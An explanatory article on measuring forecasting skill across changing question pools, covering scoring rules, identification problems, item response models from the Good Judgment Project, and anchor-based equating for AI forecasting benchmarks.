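# Telling real improvement in AI forecasting from easier questions

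## Why a better score need not mean a better forecaster

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events, such as a regulator approving a drug by December or a ceasefire holding through the summer. People compete at it on websites such as Metaculus and in research tournaments. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make such forecasts too. Researchers track their accuracy, partly because good forecasts help people make decisions and partly because forecasting requires several reasoning abilities at once. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives language models 500 questions every two weeks, and Metaculus holds tournaments for forecasting bots.

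The questions in forecasting contests keep changing because a question can't be reused once its outcome is known. When average scores improve from one year to the next, the systems may have become better at forecasting, the questions may have become easier, or both. Evaluators observe only scores, but they want to measure skill, which Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, define as a tendency to do consistently well relative to others across many forecasting tasks.

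### From a question to a score

A forecasting question needs wording precise enough that someone can settle it later without argument. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents do most of this work. Starting from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts, the agents drafted 14,073 questions and filtered them down to 1,499, with outcomes due between mid-October and the end of December 2025. One asked whether the official count of US measles cases for 2025 would reach 2,000. In January 2026 the agents resolved the questions, determining each outcome so that forecasts could be scored. They resolved 436 as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled the other five. An expert who checked 100 of these resolutions by hand found four mistakes, so a little of the noise in any score comes from incorrect resolutions.

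The usual score for a yes/no question is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 80% earns (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some researchers, Atanasov and Himmelstein among them, double the figure, so that the scale runs to 2 and the constant 50% earns 0.5. It pays to check which version a paper uses before comparing numbers.)

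The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. For the same 80% forecast, it is ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a log score of minus infinity, which makes their average log score minus infinity however good their other forecasts are.

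Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect the best result by reporting the probability they actually believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) counts this property as the Brier score's main virtue. But it applies to each question separately and does not make scores on different questions comparable. Suppose an event has a true chance p and the forecaster knows it. The forecaster's Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is p(1 − p). This perfect forecaster therefore expects a score of 0.0475 on questions with a true chance of 95% and 0.24 on questions with a true chance of 60%, which is about five times worse even though the forecaster made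 no mistake.

If a pool contains only these two kinds of question and 30% are easy, the expected average score is 0.3 × 0.0475 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.182. If the easy share rises to 70%, the average falls to 0.105, an improvement of 0.077 even though the forecaster was already perfect. For comparison, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimate in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that the best models on ForecastBench improve by about 0.016 a year. Switching to the log score does not help, because the same shift in the mix raises the expected average from −0.53 to −0.34.

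The "true chance" of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who has read the headlines may be right to put a bill's passage at 60%, while one who has talked to the committee may be right to put it at 90%. Both can be calibrated, meaning that events they give a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The second expects a score of 0.09 instead of 0.24 and is the better forecaster. So p(1 − p) is a floor only for a given state of knowledge, and much of what evaluators mean by skill is the ability to reach a lower floor through research or better judgment. A fall in the average score from 0.24 to 0.09 could therefore come from real progress or from easier questions.

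### What two separate periods cannot reveal

A simple model makes the difficulty exact. Write each score as

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise,

where a low forecaster effect means a good forecaster and a low question effect means an easy question. Suppose the systems tested last year averaged 0.18, and that different systems, on different questions, averaged 0.11 this year. Perhaps the new systems are 0.07 better and the questions are as hard as before. Perhaps the systems are equally good and the questions are 0.07 easier. Or take any constant at all, subtract it from every forecaster effect in the second year and add it to every question effect in that year. Each predicted score stays exactly where it was, so the data fit all of these stories equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data of the same sort does not cure it, and a million questions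 a year would leave the constant as free as a hundred do.

Labour economists face the same problem when they split wages into a part due to the worker and a part due to the firm. They draw a graph with a line between each worker and every firm that has employed that worker. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) states that each connected piece of the graph needs its own arbitrary zero point. Differences between workers are meaningful only within a piece, because the zero points of different pieces are unrelated. *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (2025) proves that a connected graph is still necessary in a richer model where the worker and firm effects also interact. In forecasting, the lines connect forecasters to the questions they answered, and two years with no forecaster and no question in common are separate pieces.

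### Three ways to connect them

To compare forecasters who answered different questions in different periods, evaluators need something that links the two groups. They can give both groups some of the same questions, have some of the same forecasters answer in both periods, or use an outside reference, such as the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

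The arithmetic is easiest to follow with shared forecasters. Suppose that A and B take part in the first round, and B and C in the second, with these Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | – |
| B | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| C | – | 0.13 |

C's raw score is 0.07 better than A's. But B answered both sets, and B's score fell by 0.08. If B is as good as before, the round 2 questions were 0.08 easier, and C would have scored about 0.21 on the round 1 questions, 0.01 worse than A.

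This result depends on the assumption that B did not change between the rounds. Suppose B is a company's bot, and B itself improved by 0.03 because the company replaced its model. Then the questions became only 0.05 easier, C would have scored 0.18 on the first set, and C beats A by 0.02. If B improved by just 0.01, A and C would be level. The table doesn't show how much B changed, so estimating that requires separate information about B.

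The other two ways of comparing scores across years rest on similar assumptions. Using a shared question assumes it was equally hard both times, and using market prices assumes the market is as accurate now as it was then. If market prices scored 0.10 on last year's questions and 0.06 on this year's, the questions became 0.04 easier, unless the traders got better, which is possible because some may now be using the AI systems being tested.

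Some forecasters can be compared only through a long chain of others. Bastani and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI released in February 2025, shares no ForecastBench questions with the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, who gave their forecasts in July 2024. Only a series of models in between connects the two. Errors add up along such a chain. For example, if each of four links has an independent error of 0.01, the whole chain has an error of about 0.02. A comparison is also less reliable when it rests on few parallel links. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025), which covers teachers and students as well as firms and workers, warns of weak identification when only a few links connect parts of the graph. A single shared forecaster is therefore enough to calculate a comparison, but it is a poor basis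 for a claim about progress.

Adding the two effects together is also an assumption. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a pool in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster foresees every rare event perfectly but can only guess at the coin flips, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the 5% chance for the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10, which is better. If nine-tenths of the pool were rare events, the first forecaster would average 0.025 and the second about 0.058, so the ranking reverses although neither forecaster has changed. A bridge built from B's scores therefore gives the right correction for forecasters whose strengths resemble B's, but possibly the wrong one for others.

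Exam boards face the same problem but can solve it more easily. They can put twenty questions in this year's paper, keep them secret, and use them again next year on pupils who never met the first group. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and question difficulty together, was developed around overlapping tests of this kind. Forecasting questions can't be reused this way once their answers are public. After the measles count for 2025 is published, a question about it tests memory, and a model trained later may have read the answer. Paleka and colleagues add that the dates developers give for the end of a model's training data are not reliable enough to rule this out. A question's difficulty also changes while it is still open, since a forecaster in March has nine months of uncertainty ahead and one in November has a few weeks. Two systems can therefore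 be compared fairly on an open question only if both answer it at about the same time, which is difficult when one of them did not exist when the other answered.

### How a question pool changes

Questions can become easier without anyone intending it, for example because the share that resolve yes changes. Paleka and colleagues say that Brier scores "are not comparable across different base rates". Bosse and colleagues divide the Brier score into parts, one of which depends only on that share. In their set, 29% of questions resolved yes, so this part is 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21, which is the score a forecaster would get by answering 29% every time. In a pool where 10% resolve yes, answering 10% every time would get a better score, 0.09. They also noticed that questions about whether a large institution's announced plan will happen within three months almost always resolve no, so this type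 of question could cause the share to drift. The share is still only a rough guide to difficulty, because a pool split evenly between yes and no may consist entirely of questions whose answers are nearly certain.

Scores can also depend on how far ahead the questions look. ForecastBench includes questions that run from a week to ten years, and the short ones resolve first. Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and standard data series. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and has an interest in the comparison, but the bias towards short horizons follows from the resolution dates. Distant questions are often harder, but an average can hide this. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models forecast the future of simulated worlds, including cities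 in an open-source version of the game SimCity. When the models predicted quantities, their average error rose from 0.028 at three game years ahead to 0.050 at ten. On yes/no questions the error did not rise with distance, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the mix of questions changing with the horizon.

When a benchmark takes more of its questions from one source and fewer from another, its mix of topics changes, even if nobody decided to change it. Of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulate, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict and protest. About half of the 914 questions from the betting site Polymarket were about sports, compared with 18 of the 722 from Metaculus.

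The form of a question affects the score of even a forecaster who knows nothing. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), on a tournament that combined human and machine forecasts, gives the Brier score for spreading probability evenly over C possible answers as (C − 1)/C, on the scale that runs from 0 to 2. That is 0.5 for two answers and 0.8 for five. Some changes of form are deliberate. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced revised data-series questions for that autumn and a new type that asks for quantiles instead of a yes/no probability. These changes may well improve the benchmark, but they also make scores from before and after them harder to compare.

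When forecasters can choose their questions, a low average Brier score can also reflect a preference for safe ones. For this reason, *An IRT forecasting model*, a paper that applies item response theory to forecasts, calls the average Brier score content dependent. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants to protect an average of 0.16 should skip every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even when they know that chance exactly. A forecaster who does this avoids the questions on which advice is most welcome.

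The standard remedy is to compare each score with the average that others achieved on the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) does this for human forecasters and also divides by the spread of scores. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does it for AI systems by subtracting the question's mean score. This removes most of the advantage of picking easy questions, but it can't show progress by the whole field, because it brings back the free constant by making each year's average that year's zero point. If every system improves by 0.05, the question averages also improve by 0.05, and all the adjusted scores stay the same. A forecaster whose skill stays the same will even seem to get worse as others improve.

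### Difficulty and luck

Even a pool with a fixed mix of questions gives different scores in different years, because the chance p determines only the expected score, and the actual score also depends on which events happen. Suppose a perfect forecaster correctly gives a 95% chance to each of 100 independent events. On average, five of them fail to happen, and the mean Brier score is 0.0475. With two failures the score is about 0.02, and with eight it is about 0.07. The chance of two or fewer failures is roughly one in eight, as is the chance of eight or more, so over several years luck alone could produce what looks like a trend.

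A simulation makes it possible to remove luck from the score. Lee and colleagues pause each simulated world at a chosen moment, ask their questions, and then run the world forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event happens is a close estimate of its true chance q. A forecast f then gets the score (f − q)², which excludes both the luck of a single outcome and the unavoidable q(1 − q). For real events, as they put it, there is "only a single timeline". Bosse and colleagues raise the same problem with their own questions, each of which supplies a single draw. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score only 0.01 better than one who says 60%, and that advantage reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions.

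Real questions are rarely independent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts American politics for 2025 in September 2024. The presidential election affects a large share of the answers, so a system that treats one result as certain will score very well or very badly on dozens of questions at once, depending on who wins. Adding more questions about the same year does little to average this out.

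Luck also affects measures of difficulty. Evaluators commonly judge how hard a question was by how badly a reference forecast did on it, so if the reference gave 95% to an event that didn't happen, the question is rated hard, however easy it looked beforehand. This mostly helps when comparing two forecasters, because a surprise hurts the scores of both the forecaster and the reference, and largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But it makes it harder to know whether the questions themselves became easier, because a year with few surprises is hard to tell from a year of easy questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* instead grades difficulty by how uncertain the systems' pooled forecast was, regardless of the outcome. This keeps luck out of the grade, but a question is rated easy if every system was confident and wrong.

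## Item response models in the Good Judgment Project

Psychologists faced most of these problems more than a decade ago, in a forecasting tournament for people. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, started the tournament in 2011 with five university teams, and the Good Judgment Project won. Its volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. They could then choose which geopolitical questions to answer and when, and could revise their answers. One question was whether the Russian company Gazprom would announce, before 1 March 2014, a unilateral cut in its gas exports to Ukraine.

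Over 4,300 people made about 458,000 forecasts on more than 300 questions in the project's first three years, according to *An IRT forecasting model*. Each person answered about 55 questions a year on average, so nearly two-thirds of the possible person-question pairs had no forecast. Each year the project named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams. It ranked people by Brier score, so a forecaster could rise by choosing easy questions or by answering late, when the outcome was nearly clear.

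### Standardising within each question

The simplest correction, described in the previous section, is to subtract the question's average Brier score from the forecaster's score and divide by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.10, a score of 0.20 becomes −1, or one standard deviation better than average. The forecaster's overall result is the mean of these values. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the version common in research on the project, which first averages each person's Brier score over the days a question was open. This version gives fairly stable results. When researchers randomly split the questions of 515 forecasters into two halves, the standardised scores on one half correlated 0.75 with those on the other.

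But the average score on a question depends on who answered it. Suppose only specialists answer a question about a Libyan militia, and they average 0.10. A decent generalist who scores 0.15 on it gets a bad mark, but would get a good one for scoring 0.22 on a popular question where the average is 0.25. The correction removes the effect of the question's difficulty but makes the mark depend on how skilled the other forecasters are.

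Dividing by the standard deviation can also penalize a good forecast too heavily. On a question where almost everyone is nearly certain and right, the average score might be 0.001 and the standard deviation 0.001. A forecaster who gave the correct answer 90% scores 0.01, which is nine standard deviations worse than average. That cancels out nine questions on which the same person beat the average by one standard deviation. The plain version also doesn't adjust for when each person answered, and it treats every question as equally informative about skill.

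### Skill, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter model of item response theory (IRT) gives the chance that a person answers a test question correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the person's skill and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has an even chance of being right. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of being right rises with skill. The table shows the formula's predictions for an average person and a strong one on three invented questions.

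| Question | a | b | Average person (θ = 0) | Strong person (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, discriminates well | 2 | −1 | 88% | 98% |
| Hard, discriminates well | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| Hard, discriminates poorly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 48% | 52% |

The strong person is 2.7 times as likely as the average one to get the middle question right, but only 1.1 times as likely to get the last one right. A correct answer to the middle question is therefore much stronger evidence of skill, although the two questions are equally difficult.

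The model can also compare people who took different tests. Suppose every question has a = 1. Cara answers ten questions with difficulty −1 and gets eight right, while Dan answers ten with difficulty 1 and gets six right. For Cara, θ − b is about ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so her skill is about 0.39. For Dan, it is about ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so his skill is about 1.41. Dan's estimated skill is higher even though he got fewer right. The difficulties have to be estimated from the answers of other people who answered questions in both sets. Researchers usually fix the free constant from the previous section by setting the average skill to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

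### Forecasts made at different times

A forecast of 70% is neither correct nor incorrect, so the model needed changes before it could handle forecasts. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (2016), started from the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever then happened, so that higher is always better. They converted it to a probit, the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. A forecast of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Probits have no floor or ceiling, which makes it more reasonable to add effects together:

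converted forecast = easiness of the question at that time + λθ + noise.

The loading λ (lambda) measures how much skill helps on a question. Each question also has its own amount of noise, and its discrimination is λ divided by the standard deviation of that noise.

Easiness depends on t, the number of days left before the question closes:

easiness = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀) exp(−b₂t).

The easiness equals b₁ on the last day and approaches b₀ far in advance. The rate b₂ is the same for all questions. For example, an invented question might have b₀ = −0.2, b₁ = 1.5, b₂ = 0.03 and λ = 0.4. Five days before the close, its easiness is 1.26, and an average person typically gives the eventual outcome 90%. Sixty days before the close, its easiness is 0.08, and an average person typically gives the outcome only 53%, while someone with θ = 1 gives it 68%. The 90% forecast has a much better Brier score than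 the 68% forecast, about 0.01 against 0.10, even though the 68% forecast comes from the better forecaster.

The model includes a revised forecast as another observation with a smaller t, on the assumption that the question's changing difficulty explains the revision. This makes it hard to credit forecasters for noticing news early. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, which builds on this line of work, argues that timing should count for more in measures of forecast quality.

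Merkle and colleagues fitted the model to 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 yes/no questions between September 2011 and April 2013. They chose these people out of 1,593 because gaps in the data would have complicated the analysis. To check the model, they deleted 30% of the forecasts at random and predicted them from the rest. The full model explained about 43% of the variance, compared with around 15% for a model that used only the question's identity and about 5% for one that used only the forecaster's. Even among these committed forecasters, accuracy depended more on the question than on the person, so a shift in the question pool can easily outweigh a change in skill.

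The skill estimates had a correlation of only −0.43 with mean Brier scores (negative because lower Brier scores are better). The correlation was −0.59 with standardised scores and −0.84 with each person's median Brier score, which largely ignores the worst misses. The person with the best mean Brier score avoided extreme errors and stayed closer to 50% when unsure, while the person with the highest estimated skill made extreme forecasts and often got even the hardest questions exactly right.

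Merkle and colleagues like how the model treats bold forecasters, but they acknowledge that its skill estimate is not a proper measure. The estimate comes from a weighted sum of the converted forecasts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%. An honest forecaster scores 0.25 if it happens and −0.25 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.05. Someone who says 95% scores 1.64 or −1.64, for an average of 0.33. The same exaggeration would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.36. The volunteers were trying to get good Brier scores, so they had no reason to exaggerate to raise their skill estimates, but a company tuning a bot for a leaderboard based on this model would.

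The same paper tests how well a newcomer's skill can be estimated from ten forecasts. In each of 20 random splits, the researchers kept only ten forecasts each for a tenth of the people, estimated their skill, and estimated it again from 66 other forecasts. The two estimates correlated 0.73 under IRT, 0.59 for standardised scores and 0.48 for plain Brier scores, and the order was the same in all 20 splits. This is good evidence that the IRT estimate is stable, but weaker evidence that it captures accuracy, because each measure was tested only against itself. The IRT measure also rewards boldness, which is probably a stable habit too. When the researchers reduced every forecast to one of five categories (0%, between 0% and 50%, 50%, between 50% and 100%, or 100%), the new skill estimates still correlated 0.87 with the old ones.

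### Building in the Brier score

In *An IRT forecasting model* (2017), Yuanchao Emily Bo, David Budescu and colleagues put the Brier score inside the model, so that it would measure what the volunteers had been trying to achieve. They rounded each forecast to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, which leaves six possible Brier scores, from 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer down to 0. The chance that a person gets score s on a question is proportional to

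exp[a(1 − s)(θ − b)],

apart from an adjustment to b for each of the six score levels, which is the same on every question. As θ rises above b, good scores become more likely, and the larger a is, the faster this happens.

Estimating a person's skill involves multiplying these chances over all the questions they answered. The exponents add up, so θ is multiplied by the sum of a(1 − s). A person's forecasts therefore affect their estimated skill only through their Brier scores, weighted by each question's discrimination. Apart from a slight pull towards the average, the estimate is the value of θ at which the expected weighted total equals the person's actual total on those questions. Easier questions raise both totals, so choosing them gives no advantage if the model's difficulty estimates are correct.

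Bo and colleagues fitted the model to the same group of 241 people, but they count 157 questions and the earlier paper counts 133. The skill estimates correlated about −0.85 with mean Brier scores, and −0.81 in a larger set of 393 people and 244 questions, where 40% of the person-question pairs had no forecast. The skill estimates also separated superforecasters from other people more clearly than mean Brier scores did. In the smaller set, the gap was 2.1 standard deviations for the skill estimates and 1.6 for the Brier scores. This comparison is partly circular because the project had picked the superforecasters by their Brier scores.

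Later accuracy is a better test, and 130 of the 241 people went on to the fourth year of the tournament. Their IRT skill estimates from the first three years explained 39% of the variance in their fourth-year Brier scores. Their earlier mean Brier scores explained 37%, and skill estimates from the 2016 model explained 7%. Bo and colleagues conclude that their estimates predict better than Brier scores do, but a difference of two percentage points among 130 people is small. The test also puts the 2016 model at a disadvantage, because that model isn't designed to predict mean Brier scores. The fourth-year scores also depend on which questions people chose to answer.

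### Discrimination and surprise

This model gives less weight to questions with surprising outcomes. It fitted the forecasts poorly on 22 of the 157 questions, and those 22 had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.29 for the whole set. Thirteen of the 22 ended in a change from the status quo, compared with 19 of the other 135. In the 2016 data, too, questions whose outcomes experts rated as more surprising tended to discriminate somewhat less, with a correlation of −0.26. Bo and colleagues see the low weights as a strength, because an event nobody could have foreseen is little help in identifying good forecasters.

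A question's discrimination depends on its outcome as well as on the question itself. Suppose the strong forecasters give an event a 70% chance and the weak ones give it 60%. If the event happens, the strong forecasters look better and the question appears to discriminate well. If it doesn't, the weak forecasters look better and the same forecasts imply negative discrimination. (The 2017 model allows only positive values, so its estimate would be near zero.) Adding forecasters doesn't help, because there is still only one outcome. Exams don't have this problem, because the right answer to each question is fixed before anyone takes the test.

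Weighting questions by discrimination can make even a Brier score improper. Suppose a question about a coup gets a weight of 1 if there is no coup and 0.3 if there is one. A forecaster who puts the chance at 20% gets the best expected weighted score by reporting 7%. The published models analysed forecasts after the fact, so nobody in the tournament could respond to these weights. If a benchmark ranked systems this way every season, developers could learn to bias their forecasts towards no change.

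### A test against a simpler model

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, combined the 2016 model's treatment of time with the 2017 paper's approach of tying the accuracy measure to the Brier score. Their data came from two seasons of a later tournament run by the same agency. In 2018, 326 volunteers answered an average of 14 questions each out of 188. In 2019, 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered an average of 55 out of 398. The 2018 data were sparser than any used to test the models in the two earlier papers.

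The researchers compared the IRT estimate with standardised scores and with a simpler model that treats all questions as equally discriminating. The simpler model is the additive one from the previous section plus an effect of the time left. They estimated skill from early questions and compared it with the same people's accuracy on the last questions of the season. The comparison covered 202 people and 64 test questions for 2018, and 391 people and 98 test questions for 2019.

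| Measure of early skill | Correlation with later accuracy, 2018 | Correlation with later accuracy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised scores | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Simpler model with time | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| IRT | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Both models beat the standardised scores in both seasons. IRT's lead over the simpler model in 2018 could easily be due to chance, and it had no lead in 2019. This comparison may slightly favour the simpler model, because the researchers used that model to measure later accuracy. A different analysis of the same data favours IRT. In 2018, a regression that included IRT skill from the first 80 questions, along with activity and psychological tests, explained 57% of the variation in people's accuracy on the remaining questions. The same regression explained 41% with the simpler model's estimate and 34% with standardised scores. In 2019, after 200 questions, the figures were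 53%, 48% and 41%.

The researchers also used the estimates to give better forecasters more weight in a crowd average. In 2018 this cut the crowd's Brier score (on the 0-to-2 scale) from 0.271 to 0.251 with standardised scores, 0.240 with the simpler model and 0.238 with IRT. In 2019 the three methods' scores were within 0.001 of one another. The simpler model runs in seconds, while IRT could take an hour or more. These results suggest that most of the benefit comes from adjusting for the question and the date, and that estimating a separate discrimination for each question adds little reliable improvement.

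### Choosing what to answer

The first two papers assume that forecasts are missing at random once the model accounts for the observed ones. People who skip the questions they expect to get wrong break this assumption. Bo and colleagues tested how missing forecasts affect their model by simulating 300 forecasters with known skill. Estimated and true skill correlated 0.97 with complete data, 0.88 with 80% of the answers missing at random, and 0.85 when weaker forecasters skipped more questions than strong ones. The correlation for question difficulty fell more, from 0.85 with complete data to 0.73 with random gaps and 0.61 when weaker forecasters skipped more.

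That result is reassuring about the estimates of skill, but the simulated forecasters did not choose which questions to skip. A real forecaster might know a lot about Japan and answer only questions about Japan. If their forecasts were excellent on questions that others found hard, the model would estimate that they had high general skill. Comparing them with a specialist in Brazilian politics would then assume that one number can describe the skill of both.

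The questions that forecasters choose to answer can also indicate their skill. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) added data on question selection to the 2016 model. They found that good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and that these choices helped to estimate skill beyond what the forecasts showed. However, Atanasov and Himmelstein list another analysis of the Good Judgment Project in which people who attempted more questions had very slightly worse standardised scores (a correlation of 0.07). They also list a study in which researchers planted questions that had no correct answer. People who were better at avoiding these questions tended to have better Brier scores (a correlation of −0.46, as lower scores are better), so knowing which questions to skip may be a better indicator of skill than the number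 answered.

### Applying the models to AI systems

Researchers have extended IRT to forecasts given as quantiles, as in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, and to comparisons across whole AI benchmarks. IRT was attractive partly because forecasters answered different questions at different times. These two problems largely disappear within a round of ordinary probability forecasts by AI, because an evaluator can require every system to answer every question on the same day. Comparing rounds is still hard because IRT models usually represent each forecaster's skill with a single fixed value.

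Suppose twenty bots compete in spring and autumn under the same names, and each improves by 0.3 on the skill scale in between. In a model with one skill estimate per bot, the better autumn forecasts are attributed to questions that are 0.3 easier, and no bot appears to have improved. If only one bot improves, its estimated skill falls between its old and new values, so it is wrong for both seasons.

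An analyst could let skill change over time, with one value for spring and another for autumn. That brings back the free constant, which the analyst has to set using something other than the forecasts. Setting the average skill to zero in each season would again hide progress by the whole field. Assuming that skill drifts at random, as likely to fall as to rise, pulls the estimated progress towards zero.

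Entering each version of a system as a new forecaster is cleaner. A company can leave a model's weights, prompt and search tools unchanged, whereas people keep learning during a study. If some spring versions also answer the autumn questions, their forecasts make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two sets. Merkle and colleagues propose something similar for human tournaments, with either a core of committed forecasters answering every question or newcomers answering practice questions that everyone else has already answered. The committed core suits AI better, since old questions may only test a newer model's memory. But unless a retained version can search for news, it knows less and less about current events, so its scores get worse and make the autumn questions look harder than they are. Progress by the newer systems then looks larger than it was.

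Discrimination is also hard to estimate because AI evaluations may include few truly different systems. In the 2017 paper's smaller data set, the average question had forecasts from 221 people. Suppose that skill is known and that both skill and noise have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of λ in the 2016 model is then roughly one divided by the square root of the number of forecasters, or 0.07 with 221 people and 0.22 with 20 bots. For a question with a true λ of 0.3, twenty bots could easily produce any estimate from −0.1 to 0.7, so the evaluator cannot tell whether skill helps on the question at all. Even with hundreds of people, estimates of discrimination were less stable than estimates of difficulty. Across Bo and colleagues' two data sets, the difficulties of the 87 shared questions correlated 0.93, but their discriminations only 0.70.

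Estimates of λ are even less precise when bots share an underlying model, because those bots tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the twenty bots fall into five families of four, skill differs mainly between families, and errors within a family correlate at 0.8. The twenty bots then provide only about as much information about λ as six independent forecasters, and the standard error rises to 0.41. A standard IRT model would still give a standard error near 0.22, because it assumes that errors are independent once skill and difficulty are known.

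Shared errors can also bias the estimates. Suppose twelve of the twenty bots use the same underlying model. IRT fits the single scale that best explains which forecasters do well on the same questions, and with so many related bots, that scale may partly reflect which bots share the model. Questions then seem to discriminate well if those twelve got them right, perhaps by luck, and poorly if they got them wrong. Weighting by discrimination raises the twelve bots' estimated skill, which in turn appears to confirm the weights. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe an extreme case with twenty equally skilled human forecasters, nineteen of whom say the same thing while the last draws on different information. IRT would treat the nineteen matching forecasts as separate pieces of evidence about each question.

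With so few independent systems, it is safer to give all questions the same discrimination, or to pull the separate estimates strongly towards a common value. Judging by how well the simpler model did in 2018 and 2019, this is likely to lose little predictive power. Related bots are still not independent, so the model also needs an error term shared within each family. The evaluator can then leave out one family at a time and refit the model. If the estimated change between spring and autumn moves a lot when one company's bots are removed, the original estimate largely reflected those bots.

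## Repeated questions and the Forecasting Proficiency Test

An evaluator can link the spring and autumn contests by keeping some of the spring bots in the autumn one. Exam boards usually link two years' exams through shared questions instead, called anchor questions. If this year's pupils do better on the anchor questions than last year's did, examiners infer that this year's group is stronger. They can then work out how much of the difference in scores on the other questions comes from difficulty.

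Testing programmes also need such links within a single year, because no pupil has time to answer every question, so each gets a booklet containing part of the test. *Booklet Designs in Large-scale Assessment* (2009), a teaching module for test designers, warns that assigning questions to booklets poorly can seriously bias estimates of both question difficulty and pupil ability.

### Converting one scale into another

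Suppose the examiners fit an item response model to each year's answers separately, and each time they set the pupils' average skill to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The two scales then have different zero points and different units. In this invented example, four anchor questions get the following difficulties:

| Anchor question | Difficulty, year 1 scale | Difficulty, year 2 scale |
|---|---|---|
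| 1 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.89 | 1.12 |

The questions are the same, so the examiners look for the conversion that gives them the same mean and spread on both scales. The ratio of the spreads is 0.89/1.12 = 0.8, so one unit on the year 2 scale is worth 0.8 units on the year 1 scale. Multiplying the year 2 mean by 0.8 gives −0.32, and adding 0.42 brings it to the year 1 mean of 0.10. The conversion is therefore

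skill on the year 1 scale = 0.8 × skill on the year 2 scale + 0.42.

The average year 2 pupil has a skill of 0 on that year's scale, which converts to 0.42 on the year 1 scale. The year 2 pupils are therefore better on average by 0.42 of the year 1 pupils' standard deviation, and their skills vary less. The same formula converts the difficulties of all the other year 2 questions.

Now suppose that question 4 leaks before the second test, and its year 2 difficulty falls from 1.1 to −0.9. The year 2 mean drops to −0.90 and the standard deviation to 0.71, so the conversion becomes 1.26 × skill + 1.24. Because there are only four anchors, this one leak roughly triples the pupils' apparent gain, from 0.42 standard deviations to 1.24.

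### What makes a good anchor

The anchors must be kept secret, and they must also resemble the whole test. If they are all algebra questions and schools start to spend more time on algebra, the examiners will overestimate the improvement in mathematics.

The anchors must also stay equally hard, and identical wording does not guarantee that. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* cites the psychometrician Rebecca Zwick's example of a question on acid rain that appeared in four American science assessments between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier over that time, presumably because the news covered acid rain more and not because pupils knew more science.

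Examiners can check whether any anchors, the questions shared between tests, have changed. *Using P-Value Statistics to Determine the Believability of Equating Results* (2024) advises American states to do this before they believe a gain, by listing each shared question's position in the test and the percentage of pupils who answered it correctly in each year. A question is suspect if it moved from the end of the test to the beginning, or if its percentage jumped much more than the others did.

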